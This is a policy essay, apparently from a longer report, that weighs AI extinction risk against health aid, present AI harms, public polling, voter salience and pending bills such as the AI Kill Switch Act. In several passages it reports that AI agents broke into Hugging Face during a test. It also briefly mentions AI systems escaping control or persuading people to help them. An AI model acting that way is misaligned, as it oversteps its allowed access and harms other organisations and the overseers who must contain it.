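Few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a small chance of living many centuries, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. He notes that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. His later models account for this risk aversion, a preference for earlier benefits, and safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous. In these models, it is often best to wait months or a few years, and longer if the initial danger is high and safety work is slow. Pausing once the system exists, when researchers can test it directly, also tends to be better than slowing down beforehand.

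The daily deaths, which add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of humanity, give a simpler way to assess a pause. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of them, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough. The case for a pause therefore depends on how many deaths AI would prevent as well as on how dangerous it is.

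Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of waiting. They assume that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 years left to live. The actual death rate is 0.8%, because most people are far from old age. If a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and there is no discounting, the best wait is about eight months at a death rate of 2.5% but roughly ten years at 0.8%.

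His calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. On the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had almost no relevance for policy because it assumed away most moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines one moral view in isolation without claiming that it is correct. That defense is fair, but it also means that nobody should cite the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk.

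Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should want superintelligence sooner than others do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But older people who think AI is very dangerous may disagree. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes that at 58 he worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he reaches 65, and that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

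The argument about poor people also assumes that the new medicine would reach them, which GiveWell's figures give reason to doubt. If young children in low- and middle-income countries died at the same rate as those in rich countries, seven out of eight of their deaths would be avoided. Most of these deaths could already be prevented by existing means, some of which cost a few dollars per child. A superintelligence might make treatment cheap enough to change this, but a cure can exist for decades without reaching the people who need it most.

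### Duties that a count of lives leaves out

Many people think a government owes more to a patient it is already treating than to a possible victim of a future disaster. The patient has relied on its help and may have no other way to get medicine. An AI catastrophe would also kill particular people, and their deaths matter just as much even though nobody can name them yet. The duty to existing patients is therefore a strong objection to suddenly closing clinics to pay for AI safety, but a weaker one to giving AI safety part of next year's new money.

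Fairness also favors health aid. A child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, while the average person has about 40 left. An AI program that saves a life for $50,000 therefore costs 10 times as much per life as GiveWell's programs, which save a child for $5,000, but about 15 times as much per year of life. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would widen the gap further, since these children are among the poorest people in the world.

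Children in Niger also had no part in creating the risk from frontier AI, so paying for AI safety out of their health programs would be especially unfair. A tax on AI companies or their chips would avoid this, though the companies might pass some of the cost on to their customers.

Counting future people moves AI risk up the ranking. At $50,000 per living person saved, the $400 billion program would need ten times the benefit to match a health program that saves a life for $5,000. It would have that benefit if a government also counted 72 billion future people who would never exist after an extinction, or a trillion at about 7% of the weight of a living person. Saving a child's life also affects later generations, but it has much less effect on whether there are any. People who agree on every fact about AI and malaria may therefore still rank them differently if they give future people different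 weight.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

Some measures serve several goals, so a government can adopt them without deciding how those goals rank. Better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories would help against natural outbreaks, accidental leaks and pathogens designed with AI. Shulman and Thornley also want better methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its makers, which might deter an attack. By their estimates, protection from natural pandemics alone justifies the cost, so any protection from AI-assisted attacks is an added benefit.

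Martin and Pindyck show that if one policy would prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism, a government should add up the benefits against both and count the cost once. Judging the policy against either danger alone would make it look too expensive. In their rough calculations, the mega-virus is among the catastrophes worth preventing at every level of risk aversion and impatience they try, which makes preventing it an unusually safe choice.

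Cyber defense has similar advantages. Stronger security protects hospitals, banks and power grids from ordinary criminals, makes it harder for a rival to steal a frontier model, and could help contain AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It offers less protection against a company that uses AI to seize power or an AI system that persuades people to help it.

Preventing AI catastrophe conflicts with some other goals. Money granted for AI safety research can't also buy mosquito nets. A pause in frontier AI development is the hardest case because it might both prevent a catastrophe and delay cures.

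Governments could reduce that conflict if they keep supporting specialized medical AI while slowing the most capable general models. Bostrom argues that if people expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would add no more to their risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. The approach would fail for any disease that only a frontier model could cure, and nobody knows in advance which diseases those are.

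## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Preventing an AI catastrophe competes with efforts against the harms AI already causes. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing among these harms. Volunteers who collected signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction wrote in TIME that they most often heard the objection that the statement would distract people from such harms.

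### The argument

The distraction argument has four premises:

1. Officials, funders, journalists and the public have only so much time, money and attention for AI.
2. Warnings about extinction take up some of it.
3. At least part of what they take would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. It would have done more good there.

If all four are true, warnings about extinction leave people less well protected than they could have been.

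Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argues that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention" (*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, reposted by AIPressRoom). Richards and colleagues think that making extinction a global priority necessarily takes attention from privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch objects more narrowly, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) when existing models already need urgent governance.

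None of these critics wants to ignore catastrophe. Buolamwini supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, partly because work on detecting manipulative AI would also help now.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and as an essay in Undark points out, the word "priority" in the 2023 statement seemed to imply it. The fourth depends on how large the risk of catastrophe is. Someone who puts it at 5% might welcome replacing a hearing on biased hiring software with one on engineered pathogens. People who argue about distraction therefore often disagree mainly about the size of the risk. The second and third premises are factual claims that researchers can test, and they could be true of research money, for example, but not of what people worry about.

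Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument differently. In their version, talk of extinction distracts people in four ways. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

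They find little support for the first three. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives were influential long before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and those in other industries, such as tobacco, usually played down risks. Companies also respond quickly to present harms that hurt their brands. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

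These are good answers to the charge that talk of extinction is an industry ploy. They don't answer Richards and colleagues, whose argument needs only scarce resources and would hold even if every executive were sincere. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may help with present harms but do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.)

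### What people worry about

The best evidence concerns individual opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced each sample by gender and ideology.

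One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

In the first study, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this "capability" question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read about existential threats. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically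 significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14* |
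| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing those immediate harms. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

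Only one result favors the distraction argument, the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, and it narrowly misses significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Judging from the third study's published p-value, its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 would be surprising.

The experiments are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss biased software or lost jobs. But the questions let participants rate every harm highly instead of forcing them to choose. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which suggests that the scale barely captured how much worse extinction would be. And nobody measured the effect of years of such headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary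 on the study, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### Press coverage

A front page has room for only a few stories, so an article about extinction can take the place of one about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't rule this out. Their control group read nothing, so comparisons with it don't measure what newspaper readers miss when one article replaces another. Counting articles on each subject before and after the warnings of spring 2023 would test more directly whether this happens.

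Swoboda and colleagues rely instead on indicators that Grunewald compiled later that year, including Google searches. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the warnings, and searches for well-known critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender mostly held steady or rose. These critics also gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.

Interest in everything to do with AI grew in 2023, which makes the effect of the extinction warnings hard to isolate. In a statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had no clear effect on most other topics. When they rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely,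 and most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI. A famous critic may also gain followers by arguing about extinction, without anyone learning more about wrongful arrests. The search data are therefore evidence against a collapse of interest in present harms, but they can't show whether interest would have grown faster without the warnings.

### Research money

Grunewald's indicators also include grants. In 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American funders, kept giving money to groups that work on present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings of extinction, and a slow change in priorities would not have shown up yet.

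Work on extinction is less likely to crowd out work on present harms where the two have different donors. A foundation devoted to civil rights would probably not have paid for research on runaway superintelligence. Crowding out is more likely when a government sets up a single fund for "AI safety" and officials must decide what the term covers.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. In practice, many researchers and organizations limit it, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this narrower definition shuts out useful work, because the same methods often help with both present and catastrophic harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data.

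They give the example of two papers that report similar experiments on an existing model. If only one paper claims that its results will carry over to more powerful systems, the narrow definition covers that paper and excludes the other. The claim may be doubtful, and it has nothing to do with how good the experiments are. People who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to make such a claim, so they may win grants that equally good researchers don't.

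The broad definition might leave less money for preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would compete on its merits and would still come first if it reduced harm the most, though they suspect it would not. But they note that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A funder who can measure a fall in biased loan decisions but not a fall in the risk of extinction may choose to fund work on bias even when reducing the risk of extinction is worth more. Governments could adopt the broad definition and still set aside part of the budget for catastrophic risks, which would let them judge each kind of work by its own standards.

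### Time in legislatures

Legislators can't add hearings as easily as donors can add grants. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and warnings about extinction persuade it to hold four on catastrophe. If the total stays at ten, only six are left for present harms. If the total rises to 14, the committee still holds ten on present harms but four fewer on some other subject, such as hospitals. If it rises to 16, present harms get two more than before. The effect on present harms depends on how much the warnings increase the total time spent on AI, which surveys of the public can't measure.

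Politicians have not so far stopped addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, though a president can issue such an order without using congressional committee time. In the months after the extinction statement, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, but introducing a bill takes little time, and most bills never reach a vote.

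Swoboda and colleagues rely more on the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill might burden companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialized models that could be just as disruptive. His choices show that bills against present harms can become law while legislators are also debating catastrophe. Passing the vetoed bill still took time that legislators could have spent on other work.

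The clearest case of catastrophe taking priority over present harms is the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organizers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That defense works only if those bodies and governments do address bias and misinformation. Members of the House of Lords later said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

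Crowding out can also happen within a single law. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models and training data. Such limits might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they would make it harder for outsiders to examine models and for small firms to compete with large ones. A bill's supporters may want to address both kinds of harm and still have to choose between them.

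### Which experts are heard

Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that if "AI safety" means only catastrophe, committees will not invite people who know about surveillance, misinformation or discrimination. Leaving them out could also weaken protection against catastrophe, because larger versions of some familiar problems could lead to it. For example, people who study election misinformation could help an official who worries that someone will use AI to undermine a democracy permanently. Companies might also use the narrow meaning to present themselves as champions of safety while resisting rules on the products they sell now.

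Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, add that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates on AI ethics. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which African and South American countries were not represented. That gap existed four years before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused it. Researchers could test whether talk of extinction has made matters worse by comparing the witness lists of AI hearings before and after 2023. If specialists in civil rights or labor were both fewer in number and a smaller share of witnesses afterward, the critics would have a good case.

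### Whether visible harms crowd out extinction

By 2026, local fights over data centers had made AI a political issue for people who rarely thought about superintelligence. Harms that voters can see might now draw attention away from the risk of catastrophe.

There are some reasons to expect this. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely even after reading only about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that public concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings about extinction have not kept people mobilized, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They advise campaigners to talk about nearby harms. But a campaign that follows this advice could win a law on chatbots for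 children without winning one on engineered pathogens.

Preventing catastrophe may have had little public support to begin with, so none of this proves that visible harms crowd it out. Catastrophe can also get more attention even as its share falls. If it is the subject of five of ten hearings on AI one year and ten of 100 a few years later, its share has fallen from 50% to 10%, but the number of hearings on it has doubled. A larger public debate may even help, because a popular bill on AI can include a testing requirement that would never have passed alone.

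Researchers could start with the data Hoes and Gilardi have published, which include people who read only about immediate harms, and check whether those people worried less about extinction than the control group did. A new survey could ask people to divide a fixed budget between reducing immediate harms and preventing extinction, before and after a data center dispute reaches their town.

For legislatures, it would be useful to compare states where AI became a mass issue early with similar states where it did so later. If the average number of hearings on catastrophe fell from six to three in the first group but only from six to five in the second, visible harms might account for about two of the three lost hearings. Drafts of bills would reveal more. If legislators working from the White House framework of March 2026 dropped safety tests for frontier models to make room for its aims, such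 as child protection, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. If no draft ever contained such tests, something else would have to explain their absence, perhaps lobbying or doubts about the risk.

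## What voters want and how much it counts

Legislators may leave safety tests out of a bill because they expect the tests to win them no votes. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast and should stay under human control. But someone who holds these views may still vote for a candidate who disagrees, because they care more about prices or immigration. *Salience* is how much an issue affects a person's vote, regardless of which side they take.

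A small group that cares a lot can outweigh a large majority that doesn't. Suppose 80% of voters want compulsory testing of frontier models and 20% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs testing gains

0.80 × 2% = 1.6% of the electorate

and loses 0.20 × 10% = 2%. She would do better to oppose a policy that four voters in five want. Her advisers therefore need to know how many people on each side would switch, which pollsters measure much less often than support.

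### How many Americans want AI to slow down

In a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The poll ran from September 24 to 28, 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections, and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Other pollsters have mostly found that a similar share think AI is moving too quickly, including 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 71% in an early May poll by YouGov (2026). The lowest recent figure is half of voters, in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

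Questions that offer only two answers produce larger majorities than questions with a middle option. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) each describe a two-answer question, the latter from an Axios Harris poll. A later Fox News poll gave voters a middle option.

| Poll | Choices | Share choosing caution |
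|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63% |
| Fox News, later poll | AI's use is moving too fast, at the right pace, too slowly | About 60% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or rush and risk mistakes | 77% |

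About 30% of voters in the later Fox News poll were content with the pace. If they had had to choose between caution and speed, and two-thirds had chosen caution, the share favoring caution would have risen from 60% to 80% without anyone changing their mind. The two Fox News questions also differ in other ways, such as that only one mentions China.

People who want AI to slow down may also disagree about which law to pass. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI. But when Fox News asked in December who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. A bill that gave the job to any one of them would start without majority support for that choice.

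Majorities in both parties are concerned about AI, though the gap between them may have widened. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump had spent part of that month arguing against a slowdown, and he may have persuaded some Republicans. But the two polls used different samples and questions, which may explain the wider gap instead.

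Polls differ on which age group is more concerned. The September poll found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, but YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to be happy with the pace (28% against 18%). Age matters here because older people vote more. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) found that people aged 65 or over made up 35% of midterm voters and people under 30 only 11%.

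### Sponsored polls and one-sided questions

Many of the most quoted poll figures come from groups that want AI regulated. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had YouGov survey 1,001 Americans. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In the same survey, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2023).

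The 72% is close to what independent pollsters found three years later, so the sponsors did not invent the public's wish for a slower pace. Their influence shows more in the choice of questions. In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, three-quarters of voters prefer a candidate who would regulate AI to one who takes a hands-off approach. Because the two candidates have no party and no views on taxes or abortion, the question again measures agreement with a policy rather than how people would vote.

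Poll results also depend on which alternatives are offered. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, told Time that people overwhelmingly want a "third path" between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein. Most people would rather not pick an extreme, so a middle option tends to do well. The industry's standing also varies with the question format. In the 2023 survey, 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, yet in December 2025 the tech industry was the most popular choice on Fox News' list of possible overseers.

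A survey is a fairer test of support if respondents hear the opposing arguments first. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents found some merit in the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five regulatory proposals in the survey, each of which was then before Congress. This is better evidence of real support than any of the two-way questions, although a survey can't reproduce the effect of months of hostile advertising.

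### Rating every issue, or choosing one

Exit polls, which interview people as they vote, come closer to measuring salience. CBS News found that over half of midterm voters considered data centers a major factor. But voters could call every issue on the list a major factor, and about nine in ten said this of government corruption and about as many of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

When voters had to choose one issue in the exit poll, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Among people who voted Republican, immigration came second. JL Partners' *How Turnout, Not Swing, Built the Blue Wave* (2026), based on an Election Day survey of 1,000 registered voters, reports that a third of those who voted chose the cost of living or the economy on a similar question, and that no other issue got more than 9%. In the Republican pollster's survey that Mills described after the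 election, 1% chose AI.

| Issue | Voters calling it a major factor | Voters naming it above all others |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | About 90% | 33%, together with the economy |
| Government corruption | About 90% | 9% at most |
| AI | Over 50%, for data centers | 1% |

The figures come from different pollsters, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gaps between the columns. The national voter poll that SSRS ran for several news outlets had a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). Corruption also falls from about 90% to less than 10%, so a steep drop is normal for an issue that most people care about somewhat, though AI's drop is steeper. On these figures, no more than about one in 50 of the voters who called data centers a major factor had AI as their main issue.

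Neither column measures salience well. The first overstates it, because voters can easily call an issue a major factor. The second counts only each voter's top issue, and it can miss the cause of that concern. Only 3% of voters in the JL Partners survey named the war with Iran as their top issue, but the firm's James Johnson argued that the war lay behind voters' anger about prices. Similarly, someone who blames a data center for her electricity bill might tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living. AI's true weight would then be more than 1%, though this voter wants cheaper power rather than safer models.

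The votes are hard to interpret. Most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, and CBS News concludes that the opposition helped Democratic candidates. But voters who thought the economy was bad also backed Democrats, and many of them were surely the same people. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republicans. CBS News (2026) points to the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and Iran to explain how Democrats won, but not to AI.

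Researchers could measure more directly how much a candidate's position on AI affects votes by asking people to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policy and position on AI vary at random. They could then estimate how much a candidate's support changes when only the AI position changes. If a promise to test frontier models added an average of three percentage points to a candidate's support, politicians would have good reason to make it, even if hardly anyone named AI as their top issue.

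Many voters who want action on AI currently have no clear choice of whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. A party that earned more trust on AI could gain from the issue.

### Where a small group of voters can matter

One percent of voters can decide a very close election. On the morning after the midterms, ABC News reported that dozens of votes separated the candidates for Senate in Mississippi. Voters motivated by concerns about AI could decide such a race, but only if most of them favored the same candidate and would otherwise have voted differently.

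Party primaries may offer a better chance, because the candidates agree on most other issues. Between October 26 and November 3, 2026, Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states expected to vote early in 2028. Of these voters, 91% wanted the party's presidential nominee to have a plan for AI, and 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. Who Decides, a group that supports regulation, presented the results at a meeting of campaign strategists and others after the midterms, and an organizer said participants left convinced that 2028 would be an "AI election." The survey is weak evidence for that. Few people would say that a presidential candidate should have no plan for something important, and in the reported questions nobody had to choose between an AI law and a health care law.

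The American figure of 1% is a poor guide to how soon the issue could gain representation in other democracies, because electoral rules differ. The Netherlands allocates the 150 seats in its lower house in proportion to the national vote, so a party needs only about 0.67% to win one. If 1% of Dutch voters cared about AI above all else, they could elect a member of parliament. The Party for the Animals first entered that parliament in 2006 with less than 2% of the vote. A single member can't pass a law, but can question ministers and force other parties to take a position. In Germany, where a party generally needs 5%, the same share of voters would win no seats and would have to persuade an existing party instead.

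### What the worry is about

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People rated each goal separately, but the gap of roughly 30 points between human control and competition with China suggests that most Americans would not put beating China first.

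"Human control" could mean preventing extinction or having a person check a rejected loan application. The people interviewed about the poll moved between different worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, but he worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, wanted protection for children and for privacy.

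Opposition to data centers has even less to do with fear of catastrophe. CBS News found earlier in 2026 that it came partly from worries about the environment and local resources. The two overlap somewhat, since voters who think AI does more harm than good are also the ones who oppose data centers. But a council that blocks a data center satisfies its residents without making any model safer, and the developer may build elsewhere.

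A question about superintelligence bears more directly on the risk of catastrophe. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building it. The headline overstates the finding, because opposition to superintelligence need not affect how anyone votes. If only 1% of voters named any AI issue as the one that decided their vote, at most 1% can have voted mainly on the risk of extinction.

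Retraining for truck drivers, age limits for chatbots and higher electricity charges for data centers would address many of these worries without affecting frontier models. Polls that group all the worries as "concern about AI" therefore overstate the demand for preventing catastrophe.

### Why prevention wins few votes

Even voters who care about a danger find it hard to reward the officials who prevent it. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a serious flood each year, and its mayor could halve that chance by building a levee. Over a four-year term, the chance of at least one flood is 34% without the levee and 19% with it. In about two-thirds of terms, no flood would have come even without the levee, and in nearly a fifth, the town floods despite it. The levee keeps the town from flooding in only about one term in six, and even then voters pay taxes for it without seeing the flood it prevented.

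A mayor who doesn't build a levee can keep taxes low. If a flood comes, he can hand out relief money to people who will remember it at the next election. He may gain more votes this way than by building the levee, even if it would cost much less than the damage it prevents.

AI makes the problem harder because the probabilities are smaller. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4% per four-year term and a testing law cuts that chance by a fifth, the law prevents a catastrophe in 0.08% of terms, or one in 1,250. Voters would notice delayed products and higher prices in all of those terms, including the one in which the law prevented a catastrophe.

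The flood example applies fairly well to a catastrophe that most people survive, because at the next election survivors could reward relief or punish a government that had ignored warnings. Extinction would leave no one to receive relief, so relief would no longer compete with prevention for votes, but it would also leave no one to punish neglect. Voters would have to reward officials for prevention beforehand, trusting a forecast they can't check. Officials' own survival is a weak incentive, as it is for AI executives, because one law changes the risk so little.

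Smaller incidents partly solve this problem because they give voters something to judge. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an official could gain support by demanding tighter controls. But the official would have an incentive to choose the most visible response, whether or not it lowered the risk of something worse. Stopping a data center, for example, is easy for residents to see.

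Democracies sometimes spend heavily on prevention, as the American defense budget shows. But voters can name the rivals the military is meant to deter, and the money supports jobs in many parts of the country. An AI testing institute employs few people, and voters would not see its success.

### How long attention lasts

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna of California, for example, called for a federal agency and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.

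By late November, the same newsletter opened with a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia and shipments of advanced chips to suppliers of the Chinese military. AI was still in the news, but the story was now about corruption and national security. Public attention often shifts this way. An alarming event brings a burst of promises, then people learn what a solution would cost, and another event draws their attention.

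Public opinion on AI has changed much more slowly than public attention to it. Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, and most still did in 2026. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 63% of voters were very or extremely worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Coxon's warning seems to have spurred politicians because it drew attention to a worry that much of the public already had. Bills, jobs and nearby construction sites keep reminding people of other worries about AI, but nothing in daily life reminds them of extinction, so their attention to it depends more on new incidents or resignations.

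Few legislatures can finish a complicated law while public alarm lasts, so a sudden warning mostly helps bills already close to passing. The day after Coxon resigned, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced new AI safeguards, including two bills he had signed. Legislators had almost certainly written and passed those bills before the resignation.

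## Turning concern into binding law

A burst of alarm such as the one that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation can help open what political scientists call a *policy window*, a period when the public recognizes a problem, somebody has a proposal ready and a majority is willing to pass it. If one of the three is missing, the alarm usually fades without producing a law.

In the summer of 2026, Congress had plenty of proposals for regulating AI but neither a willing majority nor much time. A year earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory government tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said in mid-September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House was about to leave until after the midterms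 (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to pass a small bill by *unanimous consent*, a shortcut that any single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

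### A bill older than the breach

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a time stamp of July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so the sponsors already had a proposal when the breach gave others a reason to listen.

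Their bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop or slow their most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator that offers them to others. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, a serious incident could be a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

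As written, the bill may not cover the breach at Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the breach began during a test. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and this limit is harder to dispute because OpenAI had not released the model involved. Depending on how courts read the revenue rule, even a newly released model might not be covered until it had a year of sales.

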